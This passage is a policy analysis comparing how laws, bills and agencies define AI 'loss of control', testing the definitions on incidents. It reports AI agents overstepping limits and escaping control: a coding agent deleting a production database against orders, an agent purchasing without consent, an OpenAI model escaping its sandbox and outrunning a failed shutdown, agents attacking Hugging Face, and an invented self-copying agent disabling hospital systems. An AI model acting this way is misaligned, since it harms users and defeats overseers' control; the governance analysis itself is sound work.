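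Davis Polk, another law firm, explains that the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which must publish and follow frameworks for managing their risks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules. It could give companies guidance on unclear terms without waiting for the legislature, but it would have to stay within the words of the statute.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's seven behaviours

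The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, takes nearly the opposite approach. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which an AI system does any one of seven things, six of which can describe ordinary faults.

| What the AI system does | An everyday event that could fit |
|---|---|
| Behaves contrary to its instruction or programming | A chatbot writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 |
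| Deviates from rules that people set | A shop's chatbot offers a discount that it isn't allowed to offer |
| Alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation | A coding agent switches off a software test that keeps failing |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | A bank's assistant gives a customer a recipe |
| Pursues goals different from the intended ones | A program learns to collect points in a racing game instead of finishing the race |
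| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent deletes an activity log to free up disk space |
| Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | Probably none |

The first item is the broadest. It sets no minimum harm or duration and doesn't require that the system resist correction. It also isn't limited to frontier models, because the bill defines an AI system as any particular model, program or tool in the field of AI. If a chatbot handled a billion requests a day and ignored part of an instruction in one of every thousand, it would produce a million loss-of-control scenarios a day under this definition.

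The first item can also be impossible to avoid, because the bill refers to the instruction or programming of "human designers or operators", who can disagree. If an operator asks for malware and the designers trained the model to refuse, the model behaves contrary to the operator's instruction by refusing and contrary to its programming by complying. Either response counts as a loss of control under the definition, even though the question is whom the model should obey.

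The broad definition of loss of control does less harm than it might, because a court could enforce a developer's main duties without deciding what the term means. A developer must take part in a federal testing programme if training its model took more than 10²⁶ operations, and must hand over code and weights on request. A developer that refuses to take part, or releases a model without doing so, faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

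The problem would arise in testing, because the Department of Energy would have to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios, "scheming behavior" and attempts at either. If any disobeyed instruction counts, the likelihood is close to 100% for every model, and the figure can't help anyone choose between them. The testers would have to ignore trivial cases or write their own, narrower definition. The items on safety constraints and shutdown would be a better starting point if the drafters added that a system meets the definition only when it keeps working against people's efforts to correct it.

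The bill has made little progress. A June 2026 version of Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the latest action as the bill's referral to a Senate committee, on the day it was introduced.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill of late 2026 is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property, so such a fall doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

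The two texts differ more over incidents.

| Event | California's SB 53 | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Counts if someone dies or is injured | Always counts |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Counts | Counts |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if someone dies or is injured | Always counts |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test for deception | Counts if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California |

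Under the FRONTIER Act, the model's theft of $900 million would count as an incident, and a model's harmless escape from a test sandbox probably would too. This rule is better for early warning than one that requires harm. But without a harm requirement, companies have to rely on the phrase "loss of control" to separate important events from trivial ones, and the bill's definitions don't explain it. If an agent ignores a stop command for ten seconds, one company might report it while another calls it a delay.

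American experience suggests that this uncertainty could last for years. In comments on another framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control. It compares the term "critical safety incident" to the wording of a 2022 law on reporting cyber attacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

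Duties under the FRONTIER Act increase with a developer's size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), each higher tier carries all the duties of the lower ones. Because a developer has to meet both thresholds, a start-up that had spent $5 billion on AI development but had almost no revenue wouldn't count as large.

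Under the bill, licensed outside assessors would judge whether very large developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the probability and size of both. Worryingly, this means that the more useful a model is, the more catastrophic risk its developer is allowed to accept. The definition would also be hard to apply in court. Judges can count deaths, but weighing a possible cancer treatment against a small chance of mass death requires estimates that experts dispute.

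### The draft that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been pitching to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or "the model evading its developer's controls", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

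Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as California's SB 53, but to limit when the government can act rather than to determine which risks a company must plan for. Lowering the figures would therefore give companies more duties under SB 53 and the government more power under the draft. The word "imminent" also makes the draft's test harder to meet, because a developer can foresee that its model might escape next year without the risk being imminent now.

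The draft also lists fewer causes. According to Politico, it covers a model that evades its developer but not one that evades only its user, and it omits chemical and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic said its leaked draft AI safety bill reflected proposals it had promoted since June, and that Congress should act on them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that under the draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. He does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on failures to contain a model.

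The objection about standards is strong. The field's definitions are still unsettled, so a law that only Congress can update will probably go out of date quickly.

### Whether federal law has overridden the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but no federal law appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. SB 53 remains in force in California, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in New York in January.

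President Trump has opposed such laws for a year. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law.

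Congress might set a uniform national standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would do this and prevent a patchwork of state rules. Hashim reports that both this bill and Anthropic's draft would preempt the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. Anthropic has since called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still before a House committee.

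If the FRONTIER Act passed with its current definitions, the harm thresholds would barely change for a developer in California. But the developer would have to report many more losses of control, because reporting would no longer depend on someone being hurt. People who care mainly about early warning might welcome the federal definition even if they object to overriding the states.

### The White House Accord and "Super Intelligence"

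The Trump administration has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the president and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

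The accord also says that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This is the closest the accord comes to addressing loss of control, and it followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached systems outside their tests. A model can breach this provision without causing deaths or damage, or deceiving anyone. But the provision covers only one way a model might escape, so a model that persuaded an employee to keep it running wouldn't obviously be in breach.

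A legal rule would need to explain "unintended" more fully. A developer might intend a model to look for weaknesses in a test network without considering the network next to it. But courts don't have to settle this, because the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He and the signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

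The accord's title uses the administration's new name for AI. On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. The order changes the terminology but not which technologies federal law covers, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

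The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An email spam filter meets this definition. In ordinary use, superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, and people often worry about losing control of it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill follows the ordinary use, defining "artificial superintelligence" partly by a potential capacity to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. An official who reads about a "super intelligence incident" therefore can't tell from the name whether it involves ordinary software or a threat to humanity.

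The phrase "human-defined objectives" probably doesn't exclude a misaligned system, because the system only has to be able to work towards objectives that people set, and a misaligned model can usually do that. California avoids the question by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives" without specifying whose they are.

Use of the new name is uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A company with California offices and federal contracts may need to use both terms for the same software in its compliance documents.

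The legal meaning could still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new statutory definition. That period ended in late November, but Giella was still describing the old definition on 6 December. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could also affect other laws, such as the FRONTIER Act, which borrows its definition of AI from the statute that the science adviser has to reconsider.

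### What numbers make enforceable and what they exclude

Numerical thresholds give companies fair notice of what a law covers. A developer's lawyers can check in advance whether a scenario involves more than 50 people, and a judge can count the victims afterwards without expertise in AI. Thresholds also protect companies from an official who decides after an embarrassing incident that it was "severe". Precise wording protects the law too, because American courts can refuse to enforce penalties under a law too vague for people to understand.

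SB 53 specifies an exact number of victims but not how likely a risk must be to count as "material". Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but a company could argue that the risk is too remote to be material. Britain's risk register has other problems, but it does include a scale for likelihood.

California's figures are also far below the top band of Britain's risk register, for both deaths and economic cost. The lower figures are defensible because classing an event as a catastrophe in California mostly means more planning and reporting for a few rich companies, whereas British planners have to compare such events with pandemics.

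Even so, the thresholds exclude some serious harm. Ten incidents that each destroy $200 million of property cause $2 billion in damage, but none meets the threshold for catastrophic risk. If the same fault in one model affects hundreds of customers, lawyers could argue about whether that is one incident or hundreds. The requirement for a single incident also excludes gradual loss of control.

The week-long cloud shutdown might also fall outside the financial threshold, despite its enormous cost. California counts only property damage or loss, and much of the cost would come from missed sales and idle workers. A court might treat some of those losses as intangible property, but a developer would have good grounds to dispute this. The shutdown would be easier to classify as catastrophic if more than 50 patients died or were seriously injured.

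SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency lost control of a model it was using lawfully, the developer could argue that the risk fell outside both definitions. Defence rules wouldn't necessarily cover such a case, because the main American directive on autonomous weapons doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed systems.

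Computing thresholds are easy to check, and a developer knows roughly where it stands before training begins, but the thresholds can exclude a dangerous model. A developer might get the same capabilities from less computing power next year, and the laws would then not cover the new model unless somebody lowered the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could only raise the threshold, which would help if it covered too many harmless models but not if a model below it turned out to be dangerous.

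## The same incidents under each definition

To find out what kind of event people usually mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They used the results to build a scale for comparing events.

### Apollo's review

The researchers applied three filters. First, a work had to contain a scenario, meaning either a detailed story of how events led to an outcome or a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it. Second, the scenario had to fit at least one of the four definitions in the EU Code of Practice, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. This left 40 scenarios. Third, the outcome had to be concrete enough for the researchers to estimate its cost, which left 12.

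Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics and two involve disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of AI manipulating people. The researchers found published cost estimates of the same or a very similar disaster for half of the 12, and made their own rough calculations for the rest. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its effects were too uncertain.

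They then placed each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already started. If an agent has opened the gates of a dam, switching off the agent prevents it from doing more, but somebody still has to close the gates.

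The researchers' three degrees of loss of control (Deviation, Bounded and Strict) range from events that are fairly easy to contain up to extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded. In one of these, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

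Deviation ends and Bounded begins at $1.4 billion in losses. This is the 2011 American national risk assessment's $1 billion threshold for cyber attacks on data, which the researchers adjusted for inflation. They don't count Deviation, the lowest of the three degrees, as loss of control because they want to keep officials from "crying wolf" over small failures. They accept, however, that some Deviations could be early warnings of something worse.

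### One number for two axes

The researchers used the same dollar estimate of economic loss to measure both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore sits on the diagonal of their chart, which gives no more information than a list of the 12 costs would. Economic loss is a reasonable stand-in for either measure, since disasters that hurt more people usually cost more, and so do longer blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises.

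Classifying events by cost can be misleading when an event is severe but not persistent, or persistent but not severe. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto computers all over the world and nobody can remove it, but it does almost no damage. Its low cost would make it a Deviation, a category meant for events that are easy to contain. Now suppose an agent destroys $5 billion worth of data in a minute and stops as soon as someone switches it off. Its high cost would make it Bounded, a category meant for events that are difficult to contain.

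Stix and colleagues acknowledge economic impact may not be a perfect measure and suggest future researchers could use effects on health or wellbeing. That would improve the severity axis. Persistence would still need its own measure, such as how many hours responders take to stop the system.

The $1.4 billion threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so a threshold of $5 billion or $20 billion would have sorted them the same way. The researchers infer from the high costs that writers mostly use "loss of control" for very large events. However, they chose works about the implications of future AI progress, and people writing about that have little reason to describe small incidents such as a deleted file. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the review, describes the taxonomy as approximate, which seems right.

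### Has loss of control already happened?

The EU Code and the International AI Safety Report were both developed through wide consultation, but Stix and colleagues found that they differ on what counts as loss of control, and even on whether it has already happened.

The Code covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. On a literal reading, this has happened many times, such as when an AI system cheats to get a high score on a test and its user has therefore failed to direct it reliably. The 2025 edition of the international report required "no clear path to regaining control", and the researchers thought it implausible that any AI system then on the market would meet that condition.

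The researchers argue against reading the Code literally. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, so an event should count only if it could significantly affect the EU market and spread through the businesses that use the model, which a single cheated test can't do. This argument is good, but it is weaker for a fault in a widely used model, because many trivial failures together might well affect the market.

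### The deleted database

In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped an entire production database (the live data that a service runs on) after its user had explicitly told it not to make any changes. Stix and colleagues point out that people easily regained control.

The deletion counts as loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the agent behaved contrary to its instructions. It also counts under a literal reading of the EU Code. The international report excludes it because recovery was simple, and RAND's definition excludes it because losing one company's database is not a potential catastrophe. California's law would not require a report, since nobody was hurt. The Cabinet Office's description of AI systems that "evade human oversight" probably doesn't cover it either, because disobeying an instruction is different from evading oversight.

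A cyber security agency might have the most useful response, even though it wouldn't call this loss of control. Ireland's would probably treat it as "excessive agency" and take away the agent's permission to delete data.

The results would be much the same for OpenAI's Operator, an agent that bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before making purchases. Under the bill, this would count as a loss of control, though most people would see it as a minor problem that a refund could fix.

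### OpenAI's escaped research model

The second case is more serious, although it did no known harm. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. The model escaped on 20 September while working on an information-search task in a test environment that should have had no internet connection. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that it found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

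The events after the escape matter more for the definitions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

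The escape probably counts under the EU Code, which covers losing the ability to "reliably" shut a model down. OpenAI did shut the model down, but its shutdown system failed the first time people needed it, so the system wasn't reliable in any ordinary sense. The escape more clearly meets the definition used by the UN's scientific panel, which includes being unable to reliably constrain a system.

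The incident doesn't count under the international report's definition, because someone regained control by stopping a single job. The 11-day pause was presumably expensive, but it was meant to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI had regained control before most of it.

The two British descriptions of the risk, from the Cabinet Office and MI5, are harder to apply because both depend on what "oversight" means. The model evaded oversight for about a quarter of an hour if the word means watching, and for nearly three hours if it means being able to step in.

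California's SB 53 would probably not require a report, since nobody was hurt and, according to published accounts, the model used a gap in the network restrictions rather than deceiving its developer. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover the much more damaging attack on Hugging Face in July. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

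OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law after the July attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Gavin Newsom has also ordered new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), so a future escape could be classified differently.

OpenAI could still get into trouble over loss of control under SB 53 because of missing documents. The company had committed to publishing risk assessments that covered this risk, but in September a watchdog called the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not done so for its latest models and may have broken the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

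The White House Accord fits this incident better than most of the laws do, because it covers unintended access to technical systems. But companies did not sign it until nine days after the escape.

The developer is usually the first to classify an incident, and OpenAI works with more than one definition of catastrophe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework, its other main safety document, may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the governance framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, but the figures resemble California's, and the EU Code sets no minimum for deaths or damage.

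The September escape caused far less harm than that, yet OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work for 11 days. The pause was a reasonable response to a near miss, and it suggests that a definition based on actual harm would exclude events that the developer treats as urgent.

### An invented case: the hospital agent

The third case is invented. Suppose an agent built on a Californian company's frontier model escapes from a test and copies itself onto rented servers. Nobody told it to do this. While looking for more computing power, it disables the record systems of several hospitals. Eight patients die, and losses reach $300 million. On the third day, investigators trace the servers and the hosting company cuts them off.

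The company would have to report this under SB 53, because a loss of control of a frontier model has caused death. But the event falls below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

If another 43 patients had been seriously injured, the total would have reached 51, crossing the threshold. That is plausible when several hospitals lose their records for three days. Lawyers might argue about whether particular patients would have become just as ill anyway.

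On Apollo's scale, the hospital case is a Deviation. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in losses adds the same number of points. Losses of $300 million score about 57.5, and the $1.4 billion line is at about 62. Including the deaths would not move the case over that line unless each was valued at nearly $140 million, far more than governments normally assume when they weigh costs against lives.

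Deviation is a poor name for an event that kills eight people. The result is also odd because the hospital case passes the 2011 assessment's lower thresholds for a cyber attack with physical effects. Stix and colleagues took their threshold from that assessment but deliberately chose the highest economic one. If they had adjusted the $100 million threshold for physical effects in the same way, the line would be at about $140 million and the case would be Bounded.

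An official using the 2011 assessment would still have to decide which threshold applied, because the agent disabled records, which are data, but the harm was physical, since patients died in the hospital.

The international report probably excludes the hospital case for a different reason. The losses were large, but regaining control was fairly easy once investigators had found the servers.

If the hospitals were British, emergency planners would treat this as a disruption to health services and rate its impact far below the risk register's top band. MI5's description would fit the incident well, because the agent evaded both oversight and control for days.

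### The results

| Definition | Deleted database | OpenAI escape | Hospital agent (invented) | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International report, 2026 | No | No | Probably not | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
| Singapore Consensus | No | No | Probably not | "No clear path to regaining control" |
| UN scientific panel | Arguable | Yes | Yes | People can't reliably "direct, constrain or stop" the system |
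| RAND, for emergency planners | No | Probably not | Yes | Results are potentially catastrophic |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation | Deviation | Losses are below $1.4 billion |
| UK National Risk Register | No | No | Only as disruption to hospitals | No apparent entry for AI loss of control |
| US national assessment, 2011 | No | No | Yes, if the effects are physical | One death or $100 million; $1 billion for data |
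| US catastrophic risk law, 2022 | No | No | No | Harm to civilisation on a global scale |
| US weapons directive | No | No | No | Covers only weapon systems |
| Cabinet Office, October 2026 | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | The system evades "human oversight" |
| MI5 | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | The system evades "human oversight and control" |
| EU Code, loss of control | Yes, read literally | Probably | Yes | People can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" the model |
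| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably not | No | Yes | A death or other serious harm |
| SB 53, reportable loss of control | No | No | Yes | A death or injury |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | No | No | No | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any departure from instructions, rules or intended scope |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Arguable | Probably | Yes | Any loss of control, which the bill doesn't define |
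| White House Accord | Probably not | Yes | Yes | The model accesses systems "in unintended ways" |

The entries for laws and bills assume that the model and its developer are large enough to be covered. The results under New York's law should be similar to those under California's.

Of the five questions for comparing definitions, "How bad must it be?" causes most of the disagreement, as changing the facts of the OpenAI escape one at a time shows. If one person had died as a result, the escape would be reportable in California and a serious incident in the EU, and it could pass the 2011 American threshold. If it had also destroyed $2 billion of property, it would meet California's test for a catastrophe, satisfy RAND's definition and move up to Bounded on Apollo's scale.

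Changing the answers to the other questions has less effect. If OpenAI had been unable to stop the model at all, the escape would count under the international report and the Singapore Consensus, and would clearly fit the two British descriptions. If an outside attacker had taken over the model, a few definitions would be harder to apply, such as RAND's, which requires unintended results. The length of the escape could affect what "reliably" means, but no definition sets a minimum duration. Who must act affects which officials receive the news, but rarely whether the event counts.

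Reversibility comes second, and it matters more than its two rows in the table suggest because science ministries and AI security institutes rely on the international report. A minister who asked their scientists whether the hospital agent incident was a loss of control could be told "probably not" on the same day that the agent's developer had to report it as one in California.

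## Gaps in threat assessment, warning and coordination

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model and finds that it sometimes tries to copy itself out of its test environment. The company's monitor misses about a third of the attempts. The model has harmed nobody, and no copy has escaped. The finding has to pass through several bodies that define the problem differently before it can lead to a national decision, such as telling hospitals to prepare for a week without computers.

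| Who has the finding | What they have to decide | Why it can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Does the law require a report? | Under California's law, probably not: there is no harm, and deception doesn't count in a test designed to provoke it |
| An AI security institute | What can the model do, and how often does it do it? | The answer is a rate in a test, with no victim or place attached |
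| An emergency planner | How likely is the worst case, and how bad would it be? | A rate in a test answers neither question |
| An intelligence agency | Who is behind it? | Nobody is |
| A minister | Is this an emergency? | There is no agreed trigger |

A warning could lead to no action even if every body followed its own rules, because each needs facts that the others had no reason to collect. For example, a planner can't score the risk without knowing which hospitals depend on a particular cloud provider, but a tester has no need for that information.

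This chain is reconstructed from laws and official definitions. No government appears to have published a record of a real warning passing through every step.

### Why test results don't become scored risks

Planners have no record of past AI disasters, so the obvious way to estimate the likelihood of one is to ask experts. Two large surveys published in 2026 did this, but neither produced a number that planners could enter directly into a risk register, mainly because of how the surveys defined the event.

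*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 111 national security practitioners and experts. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed them between 30 April and 15 July 2026, asking more than 70 questions on subjects from AI timelines to nuclear weapons. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

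Respondents estimated how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10%. But the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%, so there was little consensus.

Some of that disagreement may come from respondents interpreting the question differently. As reported, it sets no minimum harm or duration, so a respondent thinking of a deleted database could reasonably have answered 100%, while one thinking of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition might have said 2%. Many respondents probably didn't have a disaster in mind. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, even though that question covers a longer period and would presumably include deliberate misuse.

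A British planner could try to turn these answers into scores. If the risk is the same every year, 33% over ten years becomes about 18% over five, a likelihood score of 4. But the planner couldn't score the impact, because the event could be almost any size. The catastrophe question describes an event that kills 10 million people, which would clearly score 5 for impact, but most respondents put its chance below 10%, typically between 1% and 5%. Over five years that becomes roughly 0.2% to 1%, a likelihood score of 2. The planner's reasonable worst case, such as the week-long cloud shutdown, lies somewhere between these two events.

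Even with a good score, a minister wouldn't know how much risk is too much. The researchers asked what chance of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% chose a limit below 1%, 26% chose 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to choose. The survey's best-known result is that 61% estimated the risk to be at or above their own limit.

That 61% is based on only 56 people, because the others didn't give concrete answers to both questions. It includes the 16% whose estimate and limit fell in the same range, some of whom could have estimated a risk slightly below their limit. Only 45%, about 25 people, clearly thought the risk was higher than they would accept.

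The survey has only written comments, and no percentages, on whether the government can check companies' claims. Respondents complained that there was too little investment in testing and that the government had no reliable benchmarks of its own. One described "no independent capacity for evaluation". A department without that capacity has to rely on the developer's word when it scores a risk. The comments may already be slightly out of date, because the executive order that gave the National Security Agency a role in testing models came out during the survey.

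The researchers acknowledge most of the sample's limits. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks and let participants suggest others, so people already worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Everyone in the sample was based in the United States, so the results are weak evidence about British planners. However, the survey closed six days before OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, news that might have made the answers more pessimistic.

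AI specialists gave estimates that sound more alarming. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 international experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk for the MIT-led study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, assuming that companies and governments took no additional measures.

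"Catastrophic" here means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers concede that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, for instance because financial losses are easier to estimate. This matters to planners because a cyber attack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

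As the paper describes it, the scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which begin above $100 billion. The least expensive of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues costed would come to $30 billion, which falls in that gap.

The study gives no figure for loss of control. The closest risks are "dangerous capabilities", with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, and misalignment, with about 17%. The first figure covers both criminals' use of a model's capabilities and harm from a misaligned system, so adding the two figures would count some events twice.

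Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. They also point out that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths produced much lower estimates. The tournaments used different forecasters, so the definition doesn't explain the whole difference, but it must explain a lot of it.

| Source | What counts | Period | Result |
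|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median of 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI causes more than 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or harm to civilisation | Late 2025 to late 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
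| Forecasting tournaments | About 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

A minister who hears that "experts see a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe" would need to ask what the experts were estimating. Planners could get a more useful number by writing the worst-case scenario first and then asking experts how likely that exact event is.

### When does a warning become an emergency?

Even if the planners get a score, somebody still has to decide when an incident needs an emergency response. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND found no clear threshold for this. They also found disagreement about which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are best. Companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, so one company might take a test result to its board while another left the same result with its test team.

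RAND also found that governments depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring for early warnings, with little outside checking. Early warning was even harder for openly released models, because people can run and modify them with little oversight. RAND recommended a shared definition, regular escalation drills for developers, and disclosure channels and protections for employees who report risks. In the invented case at the start of this section, these channels and protections could help a worried tester warn the government even if the company's lawyers correctly concluded that the law didn't require a report.

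The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a scale that could supply the missing threshold. The scale lists seven behaviours to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing unintended goals in new situations, and drifting from intended behaviour over time. The warning level rises as evidence of these behaviours accumulates.

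The Hugging Face breach is one test of the scale. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish.

| Level | What observers have seen | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs | No |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Arguably, because the agents were taking a test |
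| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree | Yes, if an attack on a real company counts as real use |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern | Arguably, together with other incidents that July |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm | Perhaps, if one of these is enough |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and harm at scale | No, because people stopped the agents |

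An analyst could defend any level from 1 to 4 because the scale combines how common incidents are with how serious they are. This works if small incidents always come before large ones, but the first incident could be very serious. The Institute left concrete mitigation strategies for later publications, so planners would also have to specify who does what at each level.

National security practitioners disagree about whether they would get any warning of human-level AI. In the 2026 survey, 39% were confident that reliable signs would precede it and 39% were sceptical. About 42 respondents, mostly cyber security experts, answered a separate question about whether the people running an AI system could regain control of it if it went beyond its assigned task in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

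Developers' legal duties to report incidents could provide a more regular source of warnings. But California and New York impose these duties under state law, and the EU's rules require reports to European authorities. An intelligence agency or defence ministry would learn of a report only if someone recognised its importance and passed it on, and an official who checks reports against a legal threshold might not recognise it.

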